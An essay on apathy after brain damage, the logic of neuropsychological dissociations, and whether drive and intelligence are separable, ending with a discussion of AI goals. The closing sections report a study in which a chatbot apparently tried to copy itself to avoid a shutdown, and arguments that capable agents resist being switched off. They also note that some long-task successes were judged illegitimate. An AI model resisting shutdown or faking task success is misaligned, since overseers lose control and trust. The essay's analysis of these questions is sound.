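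People with higher fluid ability improved more on both tasks. This makes the method less promising as a treatment, since people with low fluid intelligence are most prone to goal neglect. The experiment was small, and participants may have been able to feel the difference between the real and the tilted coil. The pulses also targeted the left side of the brain, whereas Cipolotti's group found the main effect on the right, though improving performance on the letter task is not the same as raising fluid intelligence.

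*Baseline cognition and stimulation site shape the effects of tdcs* (2026) reports the opposite pattern of benefits from a weak electrical current. When researchers stimulated the area where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet, people with lower fluid intelligence improved more on verbal fluency, while those with higher fluid intelligence improved little or got worse. This does not directly conflict with Arabacı's result, because the method, site and task all differed.

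Reviews from December 2025 give little reason to expect large effects from electrical brain stimulation. *Multifocal transcranial electrical stimulation to enhance cognitive functions* reports that steady currents applied at several sites at once, mostly over frontal and parietal areas, have generally made a negligible difference to performance, although working memory improved in one recent experiment with a demanding task. *Exploring the n-back task* reports small or inconsistent effects from a single session of steady current, and more reliable benefits from current that alternates at theta, a slow brain rhythm. These experiments mostly concern memory and attention in the laboratory, and do not show that stimulation helps people carry out plans at home.

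### Which parts of goal pursuit depend on fluid intelligence

Fluid intelligence is most closely related to how well people perform in the first stage of an unfamiliar task, when they have to turn instructions into action and keep following all of them. Someone who is poor at this may follow two rules out of three without noticing the omission. The relationship should weaken with practice. In one of Duncan's early experiments, people's speed at finding the odd one out among four drawings became less closely related to fluid intelligence as they repeated the same kind of search. The relationship returned when the kind of search began to change on every trial.

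The ability to divide time between several jobs seems to be largely separate from fluid intelligence. The Hotel task has only a few simple rules and requires no difficult reasoning. Patients fail because they do not leave one job to start another, and they do badly even when their fluid intelligence matches that of healthy people. The gambling results show that the ability to judge what options are worth overlaps only partly with fluid intelligence.

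None of these experiments measured whether people start things unprompted or work harder for a larger reward. The best evidence on that still comes from LD, the kitchen aide, whose Raven's score did not rise as his drive returned. If his apathy had come from a loss of fluid intelligence, his score and his drive should have improved together.

EVR and the three patients in Lamb's Conduit Street may well have lost fluid intelligence that their Wechsler scores did not show. But patient C, whose Wechsler IQ was 128, still had a Culture Fair IQ of 99, which is about average. Most people with average fluid intelligence can buy a loaf of bread, keep an appointment and hold down a job. Even if EVR's fluid intelligence had fallen to that level, he could still have reasoned as well as millions of people who manage their lives without his difficulties.

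## What a dissociation after brain damage can prove

LD, the kitchen aide, had an average score of 99 on Raven's Matrices at a time when he still did very little unprompted. Neuropsychologists call this a dissociation, because he had lost one ability and kept another. It is tempting to conclude that drive and fluid intelligence depend on separate systems in the brain. That conclusion needs several premises:

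1. After a brain injury, a patient does badly at A (starting things unprompted) but normally at B (solving new problems).
2. The patient was normal at A before the injury and has not declined at B since.
3. The gap between A and B is too large to be due to chance.
4. A is not simply more demanding than B.
5. The injury took something away from a normal brain, and the rest works as it did before.
6. The patient's brain was organised like other people's.
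7. Therefore A and B depend on separate systems, in this patient and in everyone else.

Researchers can test the first four premises, at least in principle. The fifth and sixth are assumptions about brains in general. Davies calls them subtractivity and universality in *Double Dissociation* (2010). The whole argument also depends on the assumption that the mind has parts that an injury can damage one at a time.

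Subtractivity fails if the brain reorganises after an injury. Penfield's patient K.M. had his operation eleven years after his skull fracture, so his brain had years to adapt before anyone tested him. A patient may also find a new way of doing an old task. Davies points out that this does not violate subtractivity if the patient only uses undamaged parts differently, but a normal score may then hide a real loss.

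Under the universality assumption, people can differ in how well each part works, but not in which parts they have. In *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, Shallice (1991) lists reorganisation and differences between people before injury among the things that can mislead researchers who study single cases.

### Why one dissociation is weak

Losing ability A after brain damage while keeping ability B proves little. Both may depend on the same system, with A failing first because it needs more from that system. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) illustrate this in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* with the example of a person with a bad knee, who may walk normally but be unable to run. Both activities use the knee, but running puts more strain on it.

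This objection is less convincing for drive than for many other abilities. Most healthy people would find the last few Raven's problems much harder than connecting a music system, yet KD never connected his. But brain damage can still impair a task that feels easy, and acting without a prompt may need more from the frontal lobes than it seems to.

A patient who loses ability A after brain damage but keeps ability B may have lost A only because A is harder. In 1955, Teuber suggested looking for a second patient, with damage elsewhere in the brain, who had lost B and kept A. He called the two cases together a double dissociation. If difficulty were the only reason A failed first, nobody should lose B and keep A.

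Two memory patients show how a second case can challenge a theory that the first supports. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, HM could no longer store new events in long-term memory. He could still repeat six digits in order, so his short-term memory was intact. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Then Elizabeth Warrington told Shallice about KF, a man with a head injury who could repeat only the first of two digits but learned new pairs of words normally. Shallice replied that this was "theoretically impossible". KF's case led researchers to look for a second route into long-term memory.

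The apathetic patients show a dissociation in only one direction, as HM did before anyone had described KF. They show that a person can solve problems without much drive, at least when an examiner provides the prompts, but not that a person can have drive without intelligence. Goal pursuit might need everything that reasoning needs plus something else, in which case a severe loss of intelligence would always damage it.

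Shallice also found that some apparent double dissociations are not real ones. Take two invented patients:

| | Reasoning test | Planning test |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 90 | 60 |
| Tom | 30 | 50 |

Mary is better at reasoning than planning, and Tom is better at planning than reasoning, but Tom scores lower than Mary on both tests. Different amounts of damage to one system could explain these scores, if planning declines steadily with damage while reasoning holds up for longer and then collapses. This explanation would fail if Tom had scored 80 for planning, because his planning score would require more of the system to be intact than Mary's, and his reasoning score would require less. Researchers therefore have to compare the patients with each other on each test, as well as comparing each patient's two scores.

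A and B can share nearly everything even when there is a proper double dissociation between them. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Both people use the same digestive system for the two foods, and only a few chemical details of the process differ.

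Chater adds that people may have a backup for one task and not another. Someone with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left, but can't write on a blackboard, even though the right hand normally does both jobs. An examiner's prompts may be a backup of this kind. Several patients with auto-activation deficit said they had no thoughts when nobody was talking to them. The damaged system may therefore contribute to everyday reasoning too, and the examiner's prompts may replace it during an intelligence test.

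### Plaut's network

In *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995), the psychologist David Plaut questioned the inference more directly by producing a double dissociation in a computer model. The model was a connectionist network, made of simple units joined by connections that grow stronger or weaker during training. He was trying to explain two patients' reading problems. CAV read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Researchers had used such cases to argue that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

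The network learned to map the spelling of 40 words to their meanings, and then to their pronunciations. Its meaning units represented 98 features, and concrete words had more of these features than abstract words. "Clean-up" units turned an approximate meaning into the exact one. When Plaut removed connections between the letters and the next layer, the damage mainly impaired the network's reading of abstract words, while removing clean-up connections mainly impaired its reading of concrete words (Bullinaria, 2005, *Connectionist Neuropsychology*).

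The network used both the connections coming from the letters and the connections among the meaning units to read every word. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan explain that concrete words had more features, so they benefited more from the connections among the meaning units and depended less on those coming from the letters. The network had no separate parts for abstract and concrete words, but a researcher who saw only the reading scores might well have concluded that it did.

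Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is mostly about the word "module", which he would prefer researchers to avoid. He says the two damaged places did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and the double dissociation correctly showed this.

He also warns that small networks can produce misleading results. In one of his own, with 30 units in the middle layer, losing a single connection could change an answer, so individual units behaved like tiny modules. With 100 units this rarely happened. He and Chater had found that apparent double dissociations in small networks became single ones as the networks grew, and that items that followed a rule survived damage better than exceptions. But if a large network is trained on some irregular items much more often than the regular ones, damaging it can still produce a double dissociation.

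Malharin and colleagues tried a simpler network, with no middle layer and 80 words. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random, which gave them 100 simulated patients at each level of damage. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level some did worse on concrete words. Damage among the meaning units harmed only concrete words.

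They counted this as a double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections. But they did not require the differences to be larger than random variation would produce, so some of their patients may be opposites only by chance, just as two people who each toss a coin ten times may get different numbers of heads. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes a similar point about another network, whose apparent double dissociations were the two ends of a bell curve. This is a good reason to distrust pairs of patients whom researchers picked because they differ so much.

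It is unclear how far this applies to drive. Reading abstract words and reading concrete words are nearly the same task, so it is unsurprising that one network does both, but solving a Raven's problem and getting out of a chair have much less in common. Even if drive and reasoning use one network in different ways, damage could still remove most of one and leave most of the other. The simulations therefore weaken the claim that drive and reasoning are separate systems more than the claim that drive can fail on its own.

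Davies argues that researchers, like other scientists, look for the explanation that best fits all the evidence. A double dissociation can make one explanation more likely than another, and they never needed it to be a logical proof. The site of the damage can also be evidence. Patients in Paris and Marseille lost their drive after injuries to the same small structures, and a repeated pattern like this is more convincing than any one case.

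### Comparing one patient with a few healthy people

The third premise, that the gap is too large to be chance, needs a statistical test. Researchers often compare the patient with only a handful of healthy people, sometimes ten or fewer. The usual method was to count how many standard deviations the patient fell below the healthy average. This treats the average and the standard deviation as exact, although a different group of healthy people would have given different values.

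In 1998 John Crawford and David Howell proposed a test that allows for this:

t = (patient's score − healthy average) / (standard deviation × √((n + 1) / n)),

where n is the number of healthy people. The researcher looks up the result in a table of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution gives extreme results a higher probability when n is small.

Suppose ten healthy people average 50 on a test of drive, with a standard deviation of 10, and a patient scores 30. The old method places the patient 2 standard deviations below average and estimates that only 2.3% of healthy people would score so low. Crawford and Howell's method gives t = −20 / (10 × √1.1) = −1.91 and an estimate of about 4.4%. With only five healthy people, the estimate would be about 7%, and the researcher could not call the score abnormal by the usual 5% standard.

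The same patient then takes a reasoning test on which healthy people also average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and scores 44, well within the normal range. Before concluding that the patient has lost drive but kept intelligence, the researcher has to check whether a 14-point gap between the two scores is unusual. Suppose healthy people's gaps average 0, with a standard deviation of 10. Then t = 14 / (10 × √1.1) = 1.33, and about one healthy person in five would have a gap at least this large in either direction, so this patient is poor evidence of a dissociation.

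Researchers who don't test the gap between a patient's scores on the two tasks can easily go wrong. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single-case studies* (2005) found that the conventional criteria very often identified a dissociation in patients who had equal deficits on both tasks. Criteria that Crawford developed with Paul Garthwaite, which also test the gap, kept this error to an acceptable level.

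The opposite mistake, missing a real loss, is harder to avoid. World Wide's *Statistical Power*, the summary of a talk on these tests, reports hard upper limits on how well they can detect a deficit in one person. Recruiting more healthy people helps only up to a point, because healthy people differ so much. Suppose a disease takes 15 IQ points from everyone who has it, and a test counts a score as a deficit if it falls in the range of the lowest 5% of healthy people, which is below about 75. The average patient would score 85, and only about a quarter of patients would fall below the cutoff, even if the researcher had tested a million healthy people. The other three quarters would be classed as having normal intelligence despite having lost just as much.

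This matters most for patients who were once successful. A man who started with an IQ of 130 could lose 50 points and still score above the cutoff. For most patients, researchers have to estimate the earlier score from education or a reading test, and the estimate may be off by more than the loss they are looking for.

### Which patients get tested and published

Researchers are more likely to write up a patient who has lost drive but can still reason than one who has lost both. Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut (2011), in *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies?*, explain that other researchers would dismiss a report of two losses in one person, because the injury might have damaged two neighbouring regions. Medina and Fischer-Baum (2017), in *Single-case cognitive neuropsychology in the age of big data*, note that some journals accept single cases only if they are extremely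 rare.

Choosing patients this way can make an unusual gap look typical. Suppose frontal damage reduced drive and reasoning equally on average, but the gap between the two losses had a standard deviation of 10 points across patients. Among 1,000 patients, the largest gap in each direction would be about 32 points. Someone who published only those two cases would have a striking double dissociation, even though most of the 1,000 patients had lost about the same amount of both.

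Lambon Ralph and colleagues prefer to test a whole series of patients and report on all of them. In one such study, researchers began with 50 people with Broca's aphasia, a disorder of speech production, and looked for those who were better at irregular past tenses, such as "went", than at regular ones. They found only ten and then studied those ten, but readers could see how uncommon the pattern was. The published work on KD and EVR includes no comparable figure for either man's pattern.

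Medina and Fischer-Baum defend single-case studies because a patient whose behaviour no theory predicted can lead to a better theory, as KF did, and because a researcher can spend months designing experiments for one person. Adam and colleagues did something similar when they tested KD repeatedly, on and off two drugs. But other groups can rarely check such findings because, as the researcher Marc Himmelbach says in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Can Stumble When They Make Conclusions from Examining Single Patients*, they are very unlikely to find another patient with nearly the same characteristics. He considers selective reporting the main problem.

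A large series can be selective too. *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions* included only 86 of 164 patients in London. Of those excluded, 60 could not cope with the tests, and these mostly had very large lesions. The 55 included patients who had taken a 12-item version of Raven's Matrices averaged 7.6, compared with 8.9 for healthy people, a difference of roughly 9 IQ points.

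The true loss after frontal damage could be much larger. Nobody knows how the 60 would have scored, but if they had averaged 4 out of 12 and all 86 of the others had averaged 7.6, the overall average would be 6.1, and the difference from healthy people would be about 20 IQ points instead of 9. Among the included patients, those with the most severe damage averaged 6.8 and those with the least averaged 8.2. This is only weak evidence of a larger loss, because the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant.

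Some of the 60 may have failed to cope because they lacked initiative, as LD did at his first assessment. The missing patients could therefore include some who had lost their drive but kept their intelligence, as well as many who had lost both. Leaving them out makes intelligence look better preserved on average and hides how often the two losses occur together.

### Strong drive with low intelligence

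To complete the double dissociation, researchers would need someone whose general intelligence had fallen severely after a brain injury, but who still set goals, worked towards them for weeks and found ways round obstacles. The London series could not have included such a person, because it excluded anyone who scored in the lowest 5% on a test of general intelligence.

The closest evidence comes from two patients whom Riveros and colleagues compared with LD. Each had damage to a different part of the globus pallidus. One had lost drive but not executive functions, and the other the reverse, so they form the kind of pair that Teuber required. But executive functions are not the same as general intelligence, and being able to start things is very different from pursuing a goal for weeks. LD still planned badly after much of his drive had returned, but his Raven's score never showed a severe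 loss.

Parkinson's patients who gamble compulsively while taking dopamine agonists have more than enough drive, but they show no sign of low intelligence. Many people with utilization behaviour do have dementia and are still active, but what they do depends largely on the objects around them.

Many adults with intellectual disability, with IQs in the 60s, want a job or a flat of their own and work towards it for months, which is a good reason to doubt that drive needs average intelligence. It is weaker evidence that drive and intelligence depend on separate systems, because these adults' brains developed differently from the start, and the argument from brain damage assumes a brain that was normal before it was damaged.

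McClelland and Lupyan show that developmental cases can mislead, because the same network can produce opposite patterns when it learns under different conditions. They trained a network to form past tenses, and it learned regular and irregular verbs perfectly. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it got 75% of regular verbs right but only 22% of irregular ones. When they instead left out the regular ending in 60% of the examples, to imitate a child who cannot hear it well, it got 38% of regular verbs right and 97% of irregular ones.

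Support from other people also makes the evidence harder to interpret. A relative or support worker may break a plan into steps for someone with an intellectual disability, much as an examiner prompts someone with auto-activation deficit. The diagnosis also creates a selection problem, because doctors diagnose intellectual disability only in people who have both a low IQ and trouble managing everyday life. People who have a low IQ but organise their lives well are therefore likely to be missing from studies of the condition.

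The whole pattern may also be impossible to find. Healthy people with low fluid intelligence are more likely to neglect part of a complicated task, so organising a goal probably depends partly on intelligence, even if wanting it does not. Researchers would do better to test wanting and organising separately in patients whose reasoning has clearly declined, including those the London series left out. The handgrip task would suit many of them, because squeezing harder for more money takes very little reasoning.

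## Whether drive and general intelligence come as one package

LD, the kitchen aide, could still reason when he had lost most of his drive. But people who call drive and intelligence separate often mean more than that. They may be making any of three claims:

- People can keep their intelligence after they lose their drive.
- People can develop intelligence without having drive to begin with.
- A person or a machine can carry out long, open-ended work without drive.

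The cases of LD and the other adult patients support the claim that people can keep their intelligence after losing their drive, but not that they can develop it without drive. These patients learned to read, calculate and solve problems before their injuries, while their drive was intact. Nobody knows how much the professor with the caudate strokes would have learned if he had lacked drive since childhood.

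The same patients are evidence against the claim about long work. KD lost his job and never set up his music system. The businessman with the wasp sting could play bridge well once others got him started, but in bridge the other players' moves keep prompting each player until the game ends.

### Frontal damage in early life

To find out whether people can develop intelligence without drive, researchers would need someone who lost their drive before they had learned much. The closest cases are people who suffered frontal damage as infants or small children.

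The best known case is J.P., whom the psychiatrist Spafford Ackerly and the psychologist Arthur Benton described in 1948. In *Life-long deficits in social adaptation and the frontal lobes*, Benjamin, Schildkrout and colleagues (2022) pieced together the rest of his life and found a film of the examination of his brain. They think the instruments used at his birth in 1912 caused massive bleeding. The bleeding destroyed most of the front of his right frontal lobe and much of the white matter in the left.

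J.P. walked and talked at age one. By two and a half he wandered as far as a mile from home without fear. He read and spelled well, remembered books in detail and had such elaborate manners that adults admired him. As a teenager he began stealing cars. He drove each one in the direction it was facing until the fuel ran out, then phoned his parents to pick him up. He found work as a bus driver, a night watchman and an ambulance driver, but seldom kept a job for more than a few months.

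His IQ stayed between 90 and 105 from childhood until his late forties. But when he was 13, a clinic rated his ability to plan and to learn from experience below that of an average seven-year-old. His IQ fell to 74 in the last months of his life, after years of failing memory and a build-up of fluid in his brain.

*The Comportmental Learning Disabilities of Early Frontal Lobe Damage* (Price, Daffner and colleagues, 1990) described two similar adults, G.K. and M.H. Researchers in Iowa reported two more in 1999. Those two are probably among the seven patients whose IQs appear in *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues, 2009).

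| Patient | Frontal damage | IQ | School | Adult life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.P. | Both sides, at birth | 90 to 105 | Did not finish tenth grade | Short-lived jobs, 12 arrests by the age of 31 |
| G.K. | Both sides, first week of life | 96 | Finished high school | 27 stays in psychiatric hospitals and eight in prison within ten years |
| M.H. | Both sides, age 4 | 78 | Finished high school at 20 | Temporary jobs, violent outbursts, a baby in foster care |
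| Iowa woman | Both sides, 15 months | Probably 99 | Capable, but did not complete her work | Made no plans and looked for no job |
| Iowa man | Right side, 3 months | Probably 98 | Finished high school | Watched television, ran up debts, could not keep a job |

Four of the five had an average IQ, but it is doubtful that they lacked drive. J.P. escaped from a state hospital and made his way to Colorado, although Price and colleagues write that he lacked drive and curiosity, and Benjamin and colleagues say he was never goal-oriented. G.K. once broke out of a locked ward, scratched an attendant's car with broken glass, signed his own name and went back in. Six of the seven patients in the 2009 study were highly impulsive. These people often acted without prompting, but mostly in response to whatever was in front of them, and they rarely worked towards distant goals. J.P.'s basal ganglia, the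 usual site of damage in auto-activation deficit, also looked normal on the film.

The Iowa man comes closest to apathy. By age nine he showed a general lack of motivation, and his injury had reached the right anterior cingulate. But even he was not inert, since he stole things and sometimes attacked people.

These patients therefore show that a child can reach an average IQ without learning to pursue distant goals, but not that a child can do so without drive. They also had help at school. J.P. needed almost constant supervision to stay on task and did best with individual tutors, while G.K. finished school under firm guidance. Parents and teachers may have prompted them to work, as an examiner prompts a patient who doesn't act otherwise.

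Their IQs may also make their reasoning look better than it was. Price and colleagues showed G.K. and M.H. pictures of four plants, two healthy and two dying. The plants had received different combinations of plant food, water and leaf lotion, and neither patient could work out that only the food made a difference. In an earlier study of middle-class students, 85% of sixth graders, who are about 11 or 12, had shown at least some sign of the kind of reasoning the problem requires. M.H.'s low IQ may explain her failure, but that explanation is less likely for G.K., whose IQ was 96.

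IQ did not predict which of Anderson and colleagues' seven patients would have trouble in life. Their scores ranged from 71 to 106 and averaged 92. The one child who got on normally with other people had an IQ of 93, and four of the six who did not had higher scores. With only seven patients, a modest link could easily have gone unnoticed, but low intelligence clearly was not the main reason the others struggled.

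### Whether learning needs drive

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed an answer that divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, as Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and hippocampus, takes up more than 90% of the brain and starts out with almost no knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn drives and sends signals that reward some actions and discourage others.

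Byrnes thinks that a brain or an AI built this way needs some drive to become intelligent. Without curiosity, for example, it might never explore enough to learn anything useful. The designers could perhaps switch curiosity off later. A system that already knew a lot and was trying to invent a better solar cell would still look for new information because that had helped before. He thinks intelligence doesn't require other human drives, such as sympathy and the wish for status, so an AI could be very capable and have motives unlike any person's.

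The adult patients fit the claim about switching drive off late, since they kept skills they had acquired with its help. But they are poor evidence for the division itself, because their injuries were mostly in the cortex and basal ganglia. Byrnes assigns these regions largely to the learning subsystem, so the patients did not lose the source of their drives. The handgrip experiment suggests the same, because patients' skin still responded to money even though it no longer affected how hard they squeezed. On Byrnes's account, the signals may still have reached a part of the brain that could no longer turn them into action.

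KD's results on the traffic-light task hint that learning can suffer too, since he improved with practice only after he took levodopa.

In a 2005 mailing-list discussion about AI, Rafal Smigrodzki pointed out that people with athymhormia have nearly normal intelligence when someone prompts them, and predicted that the first useful general AI would similarly lack drive. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005), an early writer on the dangers of AI, disagreed in *The athymhormic AI*. He argued that thinking itself involves choices about what to consider, how long to spend on it and which information is worth having. An AI without goals would make these choices badly and fall behind its rivals. In his view, people who lose the motivation to eat can still think only because evolution gave them separate mechanisms for the two, where a good designer would have used one.

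Several patients reported empty minds, and the professor failed to come up with sorting rules by himself. Both findings support Yudkowsky's view, but LD's Raven's score is evidence against it. A hard Raven's problem takes several steps, and no examiner prompts each one, so LD must have been choosing for himself what to look at next. Some control over thinking evidently survives the loss of the drive to start, at least for the few minutes a problem lasts.

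### Goals and survival

In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that intelligence gives a system the means to reach a goal but not the goal itself. Animals want to survive because natural selection favoured those that did. AI systems did not evolve that way, so they need not have a survival instinct or an urge to dominate. The psychologist Steven Pinker made much the same argument in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018). "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote, arguing that the two go together in people only because of how our species evolved.

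Patients like LD support the idea that someone can have the ability to solve a problem without the motivation to act on it. These cases don't show that AI systems will lack dangerous wants, because that depends on how people build them.

EVR's case complicates another part of Pinker's argument. Pinker dismisses the fear that an AI would pursue one goal and ruin everything else, because he thinks that choosing well between conflicting goals is part of intelligence. EVR did well on intelligence tests but could not choose well between his options. By Pinker's definition, he had lost a large part of his intelligence that the tests did not measure. But if the tests are a fair measure, a system could be intelligent and still choose badly.

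The philosopher Nick Bostrom also separates intelligence from goals, but he makes a different claim. His orthogonality thesis, described in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, a brilliant AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends.

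The thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent has, whereas the apathetic patients raise the question of whether it must have any. KD had an ordinary wish to listen to music, but it had no effect on what he did. Bostrom notes that an agent may count as having a motivation only if the motivation is connected to the processes that produce its decisions. By that standard, KD only partly had a motivation to listen to music.

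Other writers address the question the patients raise. *The Selfish Machine* suggests that two equally smart beings could have completely different aims, or have none and simply sit there. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Eric Drexler uses Bostrom's word "orthogonal" for a similar idea, that a highly intelligent system need not have goals of its own or act spontaneously. LD's case is relevant to Drexler's idea in a way that it is not to Bostrom's.

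Bostrom also argues that an AI with no survival instinct might still resist being switched off. Almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that still exists, so an intelligent agent with a long-term goal would have reason to protect itself. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton holds a similar view. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes an experiment from which he concluded that chatbots "want to survive like we do". But the researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, and had given it an email announcing its shutdown and explaining how it might copy itself to another server. Its behaviour could have come entirely from the goal they gave it.

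The case of Mr. M, who sank to the bottom of his pool, shows that a person can recognise a threat to his life without being moved to act. This does not refute Bostrom or Hinton, because their argument is about agents that are already pursuing something, and Mr. M was not pursuing anything at that moment. Their argument therefore depends on whether an AI keeps pursuing a goal, and it applies little to a system that stops as readily as he did.

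### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks that an AI able to do long tasks will almost by definition be pursuing something. In his 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he says that a system "wants" an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares makes no claim about what such a system feels.

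Long projects in the real world run into surprises, so finishing one requires repeatedly finding new ways to reach the same target. Soares adds that the target may not be the one the developers intended, just as people evolved to want good food and company and then invented birth control. A system that is good at removing obstacles might also treat an attempt to shut it down as an obstacle.

The patients fit the central claim well. LD could solve short problems with little drive, and nobody in these case reports completed a long project without either drive or constant help. But they fit partly because of how wanting is defined, and Soares calls that definition almost tautological. If an apathetic patient had written a novel in spite of setbacks, he would count as having wanted to write it.

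The definition also combines abilities that brain damage can separate. EVR wanted a business in the ordinary sense and pursued it unprompted. But he would hardly count as wanting it in Soares's sense, because he so rarely got what he pursued. An AI might likewise be strong at some parts of goal pursuit and weak at others. A review posted with the essay also objects that an AI could want both to finish a long task and to be honest and helpful, and that the second desire might override the first when they conflict.

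AI agents now complete long tasks without being prompted at each step. The research organisation METR measures this by the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and as of October 2026 METR estimated that such figures had been doubling roughly every 129 days since 2023. Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had no figures, so the best agents could probably do more. However, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of over eight hours illegitimate.

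Drexler describes current AI systems as applying their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role, which would also be a fair description of the professor in the consulting room. But a single instruction can keep these agents working through a task that would take a person all day, while patients with auto-activation deficit tend to stop unless someone keeps encouraging them. The patients usually have trouble with both starting and continuing, whereas an AI agent may never begin anything by itself and still keep going once it has begun. The agent's success is evidence that long tasks can be done without unprompted starting, but not that they can be done without persistence.

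Developers can also train for persistence through reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for finishing a task and so strengthen whatever behaviour led it to finish. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis, connects this kind of training with the recent speed-up in task length, from about a threefold increase a year before 2024 to about tenfold. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) treats persistence as one of several skills behind success on long tasks and proposes simple tests for them. Rewards could not train KD in the same way, because he hardly responded to them until his doctors gave him a drug. His inertia came from an injury, whereas an AI system waits for instructions because people built it and set it up that way, and they could have it start things by itself instead.
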